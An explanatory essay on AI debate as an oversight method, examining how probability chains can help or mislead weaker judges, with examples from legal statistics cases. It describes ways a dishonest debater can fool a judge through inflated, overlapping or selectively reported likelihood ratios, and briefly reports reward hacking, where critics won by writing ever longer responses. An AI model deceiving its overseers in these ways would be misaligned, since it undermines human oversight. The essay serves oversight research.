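# When explicit probability chains help or mislead human judges in AI debate

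## What are AI debate and probability chains?

AI debate is a method of overseeing AI in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than either of them picks the winner. The judge may be a person or a weaker AI model. A probability chain is an argument that states several probabilities, or ratios of probabilities, and multiplies them to reach a conclusion. The usual rules of debate allow such arguments, but it is not obvious whether they help the judge. A chain might show exactly where the two sides disagree, or it might give a wrong answer false precision. No published experiment seems to have varied only whether AI debaters put numbers on their claims. Most conclusions must therefore be inferred from related evidence, such as research on jurors and DNA statistics, or debate experiments designed to test something else.

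### Debate and its judge

Developers commonly train AI systems on human judgement. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and the first model trains to score well on the predictions. This works as long as people can tell a good output from a bad one. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) warn in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* that it may stop working once AI systems match or exceed people across many tasks, because raters could no longer efficiently judge the quality of an answer or its justification.

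Debate began as a response to that problem. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) sorted tasks by what a person can still do. People can demonstrate some tasks. They cannot perform others, such as a simulated robot's backflip, but can recognise when they go well. For a third group, the flaws in an answer are too subtle for a person to find unaided, so it would help to have a second system that points them out. But an alleged flaw may itself be wrong, so something has to be able to answer it, and that answer may have flaws too. Continuing this exchange leads to two systems arguing in front of a judge.

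In the debate game that Irving and colleagues propose, two AI systems see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge reads everything and names a winner, and one side's win is the other's loss. In their running example, the question is where to go on holiday, and Alice says Alaska while Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If both debaters play well, each picks its strongest line of argument, so the judge can settle just the point where that line ends, without surveying everything that bears on the choice. The method depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical matter.

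Debate setups differ considerably in what the judge can see. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, had people debate questions about science-fiction stories that the judge could not read. Debaters could write up to 750 characters a turn, including up to 250 of verbatim quotation, and the software highlighted genuine quotations so that the judge could rely on them. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, instead showed an AI judge the whole problem and the proposed answer, so the judge's disadvantage was a lack of skill. Neither judge would have an easy way to check a numerical claim about evidence. For example, software that verifies quotations cannot confirm that a quoted sentence is five times more probable if one answer is true than if the other is.

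Irving and colleagues let the debaters choose their own answers, which could be the same. Experimenters more often assign one debater the right answer and the other a wrong one, so that one debater always argues for something false.

### From verdict to reward

The verdict also serves as a training signal. The winner receives a higher reward than the loser, and reinforcement learning makes the winner's behavior more likely in future debates. Once trained, the system can answer users' questions directly, without a debate.

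*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a current example. RLAIF is RLHF with an AI model in place of the human raters. A single model plays both parts, first solving a mathematics problem and then criticising the solution. A weaker judge model votes eight times on whether the solution is right. If six votes favour the solver, the solver's reward is 0.75 and the critic's 0.25. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure progress, because the tasks that most need debate have no answer key.

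A judge can also give a probability instead of a vote. In Michael and colleagues' study, judges divided 100% between the two answers in each round. At the end, each debater scored the base-2 logarithm of the probability on their own answer. The judge scored the base-2 logarithm of the probability on the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each time they had prolonged the debate. Under these rules, the judge does best on average by reporting honest beliefs, while each debater does best by raising the judge's probability on their own answer. The study used the scores for a leaderboard, not to train models.

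Human judges are expensive, so Irving and colleagues suggested training a model to predict human verdicts and letting it judge most of the debates. The model would also learn the judges' habits. If they tend to side with whoever offers a calculation, so will the model, and debaters will learn to offer calculations whether or not they are sound. Something similar happened with length in Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, where critics without a word limit wrote more and more and came to win almost every time. Some wrong verdicts also do more harm than others. Elasky and colleagues point out that endorsing a wrong answer teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward.

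Researchers compare debate with *consultancy*, a baseline from Michael and colleagues, to find out whether the second debater adds anything. In consultancy, a single expert, the consultant, argues for an assigned answer, which is correct half the time. The judge can ask questions but hears no opponent. Michael and colleagues doubled the consultant's length limits so that the judge could read as much per round as in a debate. They intended consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, in which one unreliable expert faces one person who cannot check its claims. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, observe that anyone deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is already in much the same position. Making the consultant defend a falsehood half the time may handicap the baseline unfairly, so some studies, including *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs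 judging strong LLMs* (2024), also use *open consultancy*, in which the consultant chooses its own answer. In both forms, only the judge can dispute an inflated number.

### Evidential and conjunctive chains

Odds are another way of writing a probability. A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9, one chance in favour for every nine against. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, is at its simplest in this notation:

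posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds of one hypothesis against another before counting the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) gives the example of an expert who testifies that the bloodstains on a jacket are ten times more likely if the wearer hit the victim than if he did not, which is a likelihood ratio of 10. It is easy to forget that the ratio needs both probabilities. Suppose a prosecutor in a child abuse case shows that the child rocks back and forth, and that only 3% of children who have not been abused do so. If 3% of abused children also rock, the ratio is 1 and the rocking is not evidence either way.

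An *evidential chain* multiplies the prior odds by a likelihood ratio for each piece of evidence. In a debate over whether a software update caused an outage, for example, the judge might start with a 10% probability that it did. One debater then offers three pieces of evidence and assigns a likelihood ratio to each.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds so far | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 1 to 9 | 10% |
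| The outage began within an hour of the update | 5 | 5 to 9 | 36% |
| The error logs name a component that the update changed | 4 | 20 to 9 | 69% |
| Errors fell on machines where engineers removed the update | 3 | 60 to 9 | 87% |

Odds of 60 to 9 make a probability of 60/69, or 87%. None of the three items would take the judge past 50% alone.

The debater has to calculate each ratio given the evidence already included, or the chain may count the same fact twice. Odds can be converted to a probability only if the two hypotheses are mutually exclusive and cover every possibility. An experimental debate between one right and one wrong answer meets this requirement by design, but the original game does not because both debaters could be wrong.

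Under Michael and colleagues' scoring rule, a debater who used such a chain to raise the judge's probability for their answer from 10% to 87% would improve their own score from −3.32 to −0.20. A judge who stops at 87% also scores −0.20 if that answer is right, but −2.94 if it is wrong, before any deduction for extra rounds.

A *conjunctive chain* multiplies the chances that each of several required steps holds. If a plan needs seven steps to go right, and each has a 90% chance provided the earlier ones did, the chance that all seven go right is 0.9 to the seventh power, or 48%. The plan is slightly more likely to fail than to succeed, even though each step is likely to go right.

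A successful attack affects the two kinds of chain differently. If an opponent shows that one required step in a conjunctive chain is false, the product drops to zero. That suits debate well, because Irving and colleagues want a single exposed flaw to be enough to lose. In the outage example, if the opponent shows that the timing is worthless as evidence, its ratio falls from 5 to 1, but the odds are still 12 to 9, or 57%, so the debater who lost that exchange is still ahead on the question.

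Irving and colleagues recognized this difficulty in 2018. They suggested that when an argument combines several weak pieces of evidence, the rules could require debaters to state their confidence in each point. An opponent could then attack a weak point only if the debater had overstated their confidence in it. The researchers noted that people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge, and that experiments would be needed to learn whether the idea works.

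### What would count as help

Numbers *help* a judge if verdicts are correct more often when debaters may use numbers than when they may not. Numbers *mislead* if verdicts shift toward whichever side uses them, whether or not its answer is true. A set of debates could show both effects, for instance if honest debaters gained more from using numbers than dishonest ones did.

An experiment could easily confuse the two. Suppose judges are right 70% of the time in debates without numbers, 80% when only the honest debater may use them, and 60% when only the dishonest debater may. A researcher who tested only the honest debater with numbers would report a ten-point gain. But these judges favor whichever debater uses numbers, and their average accuracy across the two arrangements is still 70%. The experimenter therefore has to give numbers to each side in turn, and also run debates in which both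 sides may use them, since an opponent's counter-calculation might cancel the effect or make it worse.

The experimenter also needs to know the right answers, even though debate is meant for questions that nobody can otherwise settle. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) recommends starting with questions where the experimenter knows the answer and the judge does not. The false answer should be plausible and the debaters should know more than the judge, or the honest side will win for reasons that reveal nothing about debate. The same article says that debates on statistical questions might make it "too easy to lie with statistics".

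An existing experiment would directly test numerical argument if it added a rule about which debater may use numbers. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. They assigned one statement to each AI debater and produced a second version of every debate with the order of the arguments swapped. Judges picked a statement and rated their confidence from 0 to 100, both before and after reading the debate. Each human participant judged only one debate. Roughly half of the judges began with a mistaken belief about the general topic, so the researchers could count changes of mind in both directions.

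### The case for numbers and the case against

A debater who puts the ratio at 5 gives an opponent a more definite claim to dispute than one who calls the evidence strong. The arithmetic then shows how much the dispute matters. In the outage example, cutting the ratio from 5 to 2 lowers the conclusion from 87% to 73%. Numbers may also ease a structural problem with debate. Irving and colleagues worried that many questions depend on several lines of evidence at once, while a debate follows only one. They proposed letting a debater summarise the evidence and the opponent challenge any item in the summary, which they thought would work perfectly if the items combined by some simple operation such as addition. Evidential chains have that form because, as Arbital's online tutorial *Bayes' rule* explains, taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. A judge with a formula can also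 try different inputs instead of guessing at the total. In a paternity case that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy works through, about one unrelated man in 1,121 would have the right genes to be the father. The defendant has them, and the probability that he is the father exceeds 90% for any prior above roughly 0.8%, so the court doesn't need to agree on an exact prior.

One objection to probability chains is that their numbers may be poorly founded. A likelihood ratio rests on many assumptions, some of them very soft, and *Forensic Statistics and Justice* (2014) concedes that courts have reason to be wary of "a false air of authority" around quantitative results. An AI debater may have no data at all behind a ratio of 5. Each ratio can also look reasonable when the pieces of evidence overlap, and the product doesn't show this. *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (2025)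 explains how a judge or jury would use an expert's ratio, but leaves open how to combine ratios from several experts and whether to treat them as independent. Another objection is that judges may simply defer to the debaters' numbers. Lund and Iyer (2017), in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*, argue that the ratio in Bayes' rule belongs to the person making the decision, and that replacing it with an expert's ratio has no basis in Bayesian decision theory. The expert's ratio depends on personal choices about which scenarios to consider and how to model them, and the decision-maker might have chosen differently. A judge in an AI debate is assumed to be worse placed than the debaters to make those choices, so the judge can multiply 5, 4 and 3 correctly while still taking a debater's word for each number.

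## How can plausible numbers multiply into a wrong answer?

The answer of 87% in the outage example can be far off even though the multiplication is correct. Multiplying ratios gives the right result only under certain conditions, and a judge cannot tell from the numbers alone whether those conditions hold.

### Evidence that overlaps

Suppose, for example, that 20% of outages not caused by an update come from traffic surges and the other 80% come from hardware faults. The changed component appears in the error logs in 80% of outages caused by updates, 80% of those caused by surges and 5% of those caused by hardware faults. If the update was not the cause, the chance of finding that component in the logs is 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 5%, or 20%. The likelihood ratio is therefore 80/20, or 4, as the debater stated.

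But the judge has already counted the outage beginning within an hour of the update. If engineers tend to release updates at the busiest time of day, that timing is also evidence for a surge. Suppose it raises the surge's share of the other causes from 20% to 64%. If the update was not the cause, the chance of finding the component in the logs is now 53%, and the ratio falls to 1.5. The third item weakens for the same reason. Surges pass on their own, so errors might well have fallen around the time engineers removed the update, and a ratio of 3 might drop to 1.2. The chain becomes 5 × 1.5 × 1.2 = 9, so the odds are 9 to 9 and the probability is 50% instead of 87%. Each of the debater's three ratios was correct on its own, but the debater calculated each as if the judge knew nothing about the other two items.

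The correct formula makes each ratio conditional on the evidence before it. If H is the hypothesis, E₁, E₂ and E₃ are the items of evidence, and P(A | B) means the probability of A given B, then:

combined ratio = (P(E₁ | H) / P(E₁ | not H)) × (P(E₂ | H, E₁) / P(E₂ | not H, E₁)) × (P(E₃ | H, E₁, E₂) / P(E₃ | not H, E₁, E₂))

The simpler product, which leaves out the earlier evidence, is safe only if the items are independent both when H is true and when it is false. *On coincidences and Bayesian reasoning, as applied to the origins of COVID-19*, an essay from 2024, gives an extreme example of dependent evidence. Someone finds unusually many hearts and spades in the top half of a shuffled deck, then unusually many clubs and diamonds in the bottom half. The second finding follows from the first, so its conditional ratio is 1. If the first has a ratio of 20, a debater who counted both as separate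 evidence would get 400.

A judge can't fix this by discounting every chain, because dependence sometimes makes evidence stronger. Half a torn ticket at a crime scene and half a ticket in a suspect's pocket are weak evidence separately, but strong evidence together if the torn edges match.

A 1964 robbery trial in Los Angeles is the standard courtroom example of careless multiplication. The Supreme Court of California's *People v. Collins* (1968) sets out the facts. Someone pushed a woman over in an alley and took her purse. A witness saw a white woman with a blonde ponytail run from the alley and get into a yellow car driven by a black man with a beard and moustache. Police arrested Malcolm and Janet Collins, who roughly fitted the description. The victim could not identify Janet and had never seen Malcolm, so the prosecutor called a mathematics instructor to explain that the probabilities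 of independent events multiply. The prosecutor then supplied six probabilities, which the encyclopedia entry *People v. Collins* lists.

| Characteristic | Prosecutor's figure | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow car | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| Man with a moustache | 1 in 4 | 1 in 40 |
| Woman with a ponytail | 1 in 10 | 1 in 400 |
| Woman with blonde hair | 1 in 3 | 1 in 1,200 |
| Black man with a beard | 1 in 10 | 1 in 12,000 |
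| Interracial couple in a car | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 12,000,000 |

The prosecutor called these estimates conservative and told the jury that the real figure was "something like one in a billion". The jury convicted both defendants. Malcolm appealed, and the Supreme Court of California reversed his conviction. It found no evidence for any of the six figures. The mathematician had said at trial that he could not give a probability that a car was yellow. No one had shown that the characteristics were independent, either. The court noted that most men with beards arguably have moustaches too. If nearly all of them do, the factor of 4 for the moustache disappears and the product becomes 1 in 3 million, even if every individual figure is right.

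The court also objected that the calculation assumed the witnesses' description was accurate, when the driver might have worn a false beard or the witnesses might have been wrong. The product was at best an estimate of how rare such couples were, but the prosecutor presented it as the chance that the defendants were innocent. This is the *prosecutor's fallacy* of treating the probability of the evidence given innocence as the probability of innocence given the evidence. In an appendix to the opinion, the court calculated that if about 12 million couples could have been in the area, and at least one fitted the description, there was a chance of just over 40% that another did too. The probability of innocence is a different figure. If nothing else singled out the Collinses among those 12 million couples, the prior odds of their guilt would be about 1 to 12 million, and a likelihood ratio of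 12 million would raise them only to even, leaving about a 50% chance of innocence.

The court said it saw no basic conflict between law and mathematics. In 2008 it accepted the same product rule for DNA matches because scientists in the field generally did, according to Prison Legal News' *Cold Case Hits Use Vastly Exaggerated DNA “Match” Statistics*.

### Small exaggerations that add up

Exaggeration can distort the result even when the evidence is independent and nothing is counted twice. Suppose ten independent items should each have a likelihood ratio of 2, but a debater assigns each a 3. Few judges could say with confidence that 3 is too high. But the correct product is 1,024 and the debater's is 59,049, which is about 58 times larger (1.5 to the tenth power). Starting from prior odds of 1 to 1,000, the correct ratios give a probability of 51% and the inflated ones give 98%.

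The same arithmetic can make irrelevant facts look like strong evidence. An irrelevant fact should get a ratio of 1, but a debater who rated ten of them at 1.5 each would move the judge in the outage example from 10% to 86%, about as far as the three original items did.

Errors in both directions do much less harm because they partly cancel. If each of the ten ratios were equally likely to be 1.5 times too high or 1.5 times too low, the product would typically be off by a factor of about 3.6, because the logarithms of the errors add and their typical total grows with the square root of the number of ratios. A neutral analyst might make mistakes like these, but a debater who is rewarded for winning has a reason to round every number in the same direction. An opponent who then argued three of the ten ratios back down to 2 would still leave the total 17 times too high.

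### Evidence and explanations that never appear

A chain that leaves out unfavourable findings can mislead even when every ratio in it is right and the items are independent. For example, 20 possible findings might each have a 40% chance of turning up if the hypothesis is true and a 20% chance if it is false. A finding that turns up has a ratio of 2, and one that doesn't has a ratio of 60/80, or 0.75, which counts slightly against the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is false, about four of the 20 will still turn up. A debater who reports only those four has a chain of 2 × 2 × 2 × 2, or 16 to 1 in favour. The other 16 ratios multiply to about 0.01, so the full record is roughly 6 to 1 against.

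The selection can be less obvious when a debater searches for anything that looks odd. *On coincidences and Bayesian reasoning, as applied to the origins of COVID-19* advises asking how likely *some* equally surprising pattern was to appear, rather than this particular one. If 100 independent patterns each have a 1% chance of arising by luck, the chance of seeing at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. *Hidden multiple comparisons increase forensic error rates* (2024) applies the same formula to toolmarks, the scratches examiners use to try to match a cut wire to a tool. It pools three studies to estimate a false-discovery rate of about 2% for a single comparison. At that rate, an examiner who makes 35 comparisons is more likely than not to find at least one false match. An AI debater searching a long document could make thousands of comparisons, and the judge might see only the few that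 looked useful.

A ratio also depends on what the debater counts as the alternative. The 20% in the outage example was an average over surges and hardware faults. A debater who compared the update only with a hardware fault would get 80/5, or 16, instead of 4. That ratio is valid for comparing those two causes, but a judge who put it into the original chain would finish at 96% instead of 87%, before considering the overlap.

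Koehler (1996), in *On Conveying the Probative Value of DNA Evidence*, shows how much the choice of hypothesis mattered in O. J. Simpson's murder trial, where prosecutors presented blood that matched his. If the hypothesis is that Simpson was the source of the blood, the only other explanations for a match are laboratory error and coincidence, and both seemed unlikely. If the hypothesis is that he had contact with the crime scene, someone might also have planted his blood, as the defence alleged. A juror who thought there was a 20% chance of planting would have to put the probability of a match without contact at 20% or more, so the likelihood ratio could be no higher than 1/0.2, or 5. If the hypothesis is guilt, another innocent explanation is that Simpson, who often visited the house, bled there earlier. A prosecution expert stated the hypothesis as contact with the scene but left out the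 possibility of planting.

The English case of Sally Clark combined a missing alternative with a false assumption of independence. A jury convicted Clark of murdering her two baby sons after the paediatrician Roy Meadow testified that the chance of two cot deaths in a family like hers was about 1 in 73 million. A study of sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS), the medical term for an unexplained cot death, had put the rate at 1 in 8,543 births for families without any of three risk factors, and Meadow squared that rate to get his figure.

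In his statement *Sally Clark Appeal*, the statistician Philip Dawid explained that squaring the SIDS rate would be right only if one SIDS death left the next baby's risk unchanged. Brothers share genes and a home, so a first death makes it more likely that the family has some unmeasured risk. If the first death raised the second baby's risk to 1 in 100, for example, the chance of two deaths would be about 1 in 854,000. By Dawid's rough estimate, the original rate could also have been three times higher, which would make the squared figure nine times higher.

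Dawid thought it mattered much more that the jury heard no comparable figure for two murders. Two babies dying in one family is extremely rare whatever the cause, so the rarity of two SIDS deaths does not by itself favour murder. To illustrate this, he squared the murder rate as Meadow had squared the SIDS rate. Of 649,489 babies born in England and Wales in 1996, 14 were later classed as murdered in their first year. Squaring that rate gives 1 in about 2.15 billion, which by the logic of the trial would rule out murder. If both squared figures were right, two SIDS deaths would be about 29 times as likely as two murders, but the murder figure is no better founded than Meadow's.

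Dawid illustrated the right method with invented numbers. If two SIDS deaths had a probability of 1 in 5 million and two murders 1 in 15 million, the odds would be 3 to 1 for SIDS before any other evidence. If the medical findings were five times as probable given murder as given SIDS, the odds would become 5 to 3 for murder, a probability of 62.5%, which is far from near certainty.

The Court of Appeal quashed the convictions in 2003, mainly because a pathologist had not disclosed test results that pointed to a possible infection. The court added in its judgment, which the National Archives publishes, that the statistics would "in all probability" have been a separate ground for allowing the appeal.

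### The ceiling that mistakes impose

DNA evidence can produce enormous ratios because two unrelated people rarely share a profile. The *random-match probability* is the chance that a randomly chosen person would match the crime-scene profile. But the court hears a laboratory's report of a match, which can be wrong. In 1993 an Oklahoma jury convicted Timothy Durham of rape although eleven witnesses placed him in another state. A laboratory had mistaken a mixture of the victim's and the attacker's DNA for a single profile, which happened to match Durham's. Thompson, Taroni and Aitken (2003) recount the case in *How the Probability of a False Positive Affects the Value of DNA Evidence* and derive a ratio that allows for such errors.

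Assume that the laboratory always reports a match when the suspect is the source, so the top of the ratio is 1. If the suspect is not the source, a match report can arise in two ways. The profiles may coincide by chance, with a random-match probability that can be written RMP. Or they may differ, with probability 1 − RMP, and the laboratory may report a match by mistake, with a false-positive probability, FPP. Adding the two gives the bottom of the ratio:

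likelihood ratio = 1 / (RMP + FPP × (1 − RMP))

With a random-match probability of 1 in a million and a false-positive probability of 1 in 1,000, the denominator of the likelihood ratio is 0.000001 + 0.001 × 0.999999, or about 0.001001. The ratio is therefore about 999, not a million. Lowering the random-match probability to 1 in a billion would barely raise the ratio, because it can never exceed 1 divided by the false-positive probability, which is 1,000 here.

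Thompson and colleagues report that commentators generally put the false-positive rate between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. Those estimates are more than twenty years old, and analysts knew they were being tested in most proficiency tests of the time. The formula doesn't depend on them, though. Suppose police find a suspect by searching a database and have almost no other evidence, so that the prior odds are 1 to 1,000. With a ratio of 999, the chance that the suspect is the source is about 50%. Without laboratory errors, it would be 99.9%. A false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 therefore leaves about a 50% chance that this particular match is false, not a 1 in 1,000 chance.

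The same limit applies outside laboratories. Suppose all three items in the outage example came from one monitoring system, and there was a 2% chance that a fault in that system had produced them, whatever caused the outage. The probability of the evidence if the update was not the cause would then be at least 2%. The items' combined ratio could not exceed 50, even if the system supplied many more, as long as the same fault could account for them all.

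### Splitting a claim into too many steps

Conjunctive chains often err in the opposite direction, making a true claim look very unlikely. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. According to Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, Silver listed six stages that Trump had to survive, including early scrutiny, the first state contests and a final "endgame", and gave him at best a 50% chance at each. Multiplying six 50% chances gives about 1.6%, but Trump won the nomination.

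The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky used this forecast to illustrate what he calls the *multiple-stage fallacy*: listing many stages on the way to an outcome, giving each a probability, and multiplying them into a small number. He blames three errors, and the first is failing to make each probability conditional on success at the earlier stages. Suppose, as an invented example, that Trump's support was equally likely to be solid or weak, and that he would pass each stage 90% of the time with solid support but only 10% of the time with weak support. Judged in advance, each stage has a 50% chance of success, and multiplying six of those gives about 1.6%. But the actual chance of passing all six is about 27%, because a candidate who passes the first few almost certainly has solid support.

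By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, compared with 81% under the invented model and about 75% in prediction markets. One win cannot refute a 2% forecast, and critics chose this forecast after it had failed. The gap between 25% and the market price is stronger evidence against the method, but it is still only one case. Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam (2016), in *A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking*, raise an objection that doesn't depend on hindsight. All 17 candidates faced hurdles. If the same reasoning gave each a 1.6% chance, their chances would add up to only 27%, although somebody had to win.

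The second error Yudkowsky describes is treating a stage as necessary when there is a way around it. Arbital points out that Trump collected enough delegates in the fifth stage to avoid the convention fight that was supposed to be the sixth. Third, people prefer moderate probabilities, so adding stages lowers the total almost automatically. *Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy*, an online dialogue about AI risk, uses the example of a claim with a true probability of 90%, split into 24 required parts. If a reader gives each part 95%, the product is 29%. Reaching 90% would require giving each part 99.6%, which sounds overconfident. The number of stages is often arbitrary too, as Peter Bruce observes of Silver's six in Scientific American's *Are Statistics Still Useful in Politics*. At 50% each, four stages would have given Trump 6% and eight 0.4%.

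Some claims really are conjunctive, however, meaning that every step must hold. Yudkowsky most harshly criticized Jeff Kaufman's estimate of whether cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later, would work. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy*, replied that his probabilities were already conditional on the earlier steps and that revival really did need every one of them. He put the probability of the main alternative route below 0.1%. He accepted that it is hard to imagine accurately what one would believe after a series of surprising successes, and that his first version had assigned too much probability to failure from "other" causes. But he thought the method was generally sound. Businesses often estimate what share of visitors will become customers by multiplying the rates at each step, and he believed this worked much better than guessing the total,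 though he gave no data.

Kaufman seems right about the method, and Yudkowsky about how easily people misuse it. A comment on *Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy* points out that the multiplication rule is true if each probability is conditional on the steps before it. But avoiding the fallacy doesn't settle much by itself. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 5%. *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* puts it at 77% and says even that may be too low, partly because of the multiple-stage fallacy, but attributes much of the gap between the two estimates to disagreement about the facts.

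*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy* describes how a debater can also exaggerate the probability of an outcome by listing alternative ways it could happen, instead of steps that must all happen. If there are twenty independent routes to an outcome and each is given a 5% chance, the chance that at least one occurs is 64%. If the real chance of each is 1%, the combined chance is 18%.

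### What the judge can detect

A judge can test how fragile a chain is without knowing the subject. In the outage example, the final odds are 6.7 to 1, and the cube root of 6.7 is about 1.9. If the debater overstated each of the three ratios by that factor, the true odds are about even. For the ten-item chain that ended at 59 to 1, overstating each ratio by a factor of 1.5 is enough to do the same. The judge can also check in the transcript whether a debater gave both probabilities behind each ratio and said what evidence each one already took into account. The judge can try the same reasoning on rival answers, as Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam did, and see whether the resulting probabilities add up to 100%. If a debater claims a ratio of a million from a single report, the judge can ask how often such reports are wrong.

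A judge may see that two factors overlap without knowing by how much. Anyone can see that beards and moustaches go together, but the Supreme Court of California doubted that anyone could collect data showing how strongly the six characteristics were related. In a technical debate, the judge may not even suspect a connection. Noticing the overlap in the outage example requires knowing when engineers release updates, which is the sort of thing a debater knows but a weak judge doesn't.

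A judge cannot see evidence in the transcript that a debater chose to leave out. Finding it requires an opponent who has searched the same material, and consultancy has no opponent. An opponent has less reason to mention an explanation that helps neither side. If one debater blames the update and the other blames a hardware fault, neither gains by suggesting a surge. Estimating false-positive rates and base rates requires outside data, which both debaters may lack.

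Even a correct objection may not undo the effect of a misleading figure. At Sally Clark's trial, Meadow compared the two deaths to backing long-odds winners of the Grand National, a famous horse race, year after year. A defence pathologist pointed out the danger of multiplying the two risks, and the judge tried to play down the figure. Nobody can know how the jurors reasoned, but the Court of Appeal suspected that the statistics still had a major effect on them.

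## What do lay people do with a single likelihood ratio?

In *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?*, Morrison, Bali and colleagues (2025) reviewed 17 papers in which participants saw a numerical likelihood ratio from a forensic expert. They concluded that the experiments so far cannot settle which way of presenting a ratio people understand best. But the experiments fairly consistently show that when the ratio is large, people change their minds much less than Bayes' rule requires. All five reviewers had worked on at least one of the experiments, and they criticise many of the designs, including their own.

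### Measuring how far a number moves someone

In a typical experiment, participants read a summary of a criminal case and say how likely the defendant is to be guilty. They then learn what an expert concluded from a DNA sample, a shoeprint or a voice recording, and answer again. Dividing the second odds of guilt by the first gives the *effective likelihood ratio*, which measures how much the evidence changed that person's judgment. Thompson and Newman (2015), in *Lay understanding of forensic statistics*, give the example of someone who first thinks the defendant is twice as likely to be innocent as guilty, then thinks he is three times as likely to be guilty. The odds of guilt have gone from 0.5 to 3, so the effective ratio is 6. If the expert had stated a ratio of 100, this person would have given the evidence much less weight than the expert did.

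Morrison and colleagues sort the results by several tests, three of which matter here. *Sensitivity* means giving more weight to stronger evidence. *Orthodoxy* means updating as Bayes' rule requires, so that the effective ratio equals the stated one or comes close. *Coherence* means avoiding logical errors such as the prosecutor's fallacy. A juror who treats a ratio of 100 as 2 and a ratio of a million as 5 is sensitive but far from orthodox. A juror can also look orthodox by accident. One who starts at even odds, hears a ratio of 100 and ends at 100 to 1 has the right answer, but would also have reached it by ignoring the prior odds.

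### How much weight people give large ratios

Nine of the papers tested orthodoxy. In eight of them, the average effective ratio was always weaker than the stated one, and usually much weaker. A stated ratio of a million often produced a median effective ratio below 10. For a suspect with prior odds of 1 to 1,000, a ratio of a million gives a probability of 99.9%, while a ratio of 10 gives about 1%. The ninth paper, a pilot study by Bayer, Neumann and Ranadive, was a possible exception. It used different answer scales for the prior and the posterior, and Morrison and colleagues could not work out how Bayer and colleagues had calculated effective ratios from the answers.

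People under-weight smaller likelihood ratios too, but by less. In a 2021 experiment by Bali, Martire and Edmond, the expert's evidence had a ratio of 100, and the median effective ratio was again below 10. Nance and Morris, in 2002, used a ratio of 25 and got medians between 4.5 and 9. The effective ratio was therefore too low by a factor of about 3 to 6 when the stated ratio was 25, more than 10 when it was 100, and often more than 100,000 when it was a million. People's responses seem to vary much less than the stated ratios do.

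Some of this squeezing comes from the way researchers collect answers. Many experiments ask for a probability from 0 to 100, and most people answer in whole numbers. Short of certainty, the lowest prior they can give is then 1%, or odds of 1 to 99, and the highest posterior is 99%, or odds of 99 to 1. Moving from one to the other gives the largest effective ratio they can express, which is 99 × 99, or 9,801. A participant who starts at 50% can't express a ratio above 99. If the expert states a ratio of a million, even a participant who understands it perfectly will seem to have ignored most of it, unless they use decimals and write 99.9999.

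Thompson and Newman tested how much the answer format matters. They recruited 541 Americans online and gave them a written account of a sexual assault. The police suspected a man seen near the scene, but he did not match the victim's first description and had a believable alibi. Participants first learned that a forensic test had been inconclusive, and only 3.6% voted to convict. The researchers then asked them to suppose that the test had linked the suspect to DNA on a tap, or to a shoeprint on a freshly waxed floor. The expert gave the strength of this evidence as a likelihood ratio of 100 or a million, as the equivalent random-match probability, or in equivalent words.

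About half the participants wrote odds in their own numbers. The rest ticked one of 17 levels, which ran from "impossible" to "certain" in roughly tenfold steps, with entries such as 1 chance in 1,000 and 999 chances in 1,000. People using this scale treated the stronger evidence as if its likelihood ratio were about 100 and the weaker evidence as if it were about 10. Among those who wrote their own odds, the median effective ratio across all conditions was only 1.5. Most of them wrote one- or two-digit numbers.

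It isn't clear which scale better reflects what people believed. Thompson and Newman preferred the ticked levels because people may find it easier to choose an extreme value than to think of one. Morrison and colleagues, who include Thompson, later worried that participants might choose a level by its position on the list, and would tick the same position even if the top level were relabelled from 10 million to a billion. They recommend letting people write their own odds, with no upper limit. The size of the under-weighting is therefore uncertain, but even on the scale that showed less of it, people treated a likelihood ratio of a million as about 100.

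### When discounting the expert is reasonable

A juror who gives the expert's ratio less than its face value may be allowing for things the expert left out. Thompson and Newman's expert admitted under cross-examination that his figure covered only a coincidental match, and not a laboratory error or planted evidence. The researchers asked participants how likely each of these was, and worked out what ratio their own answers implied. Their formula adds a frame-up probability, FUP, to the false-positive formula for DNA evidence:

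likelihood ratio = 1 / (FUP + RMP × (1 − FUP) + FPP × (1 − RMP) × (1 − FUP))

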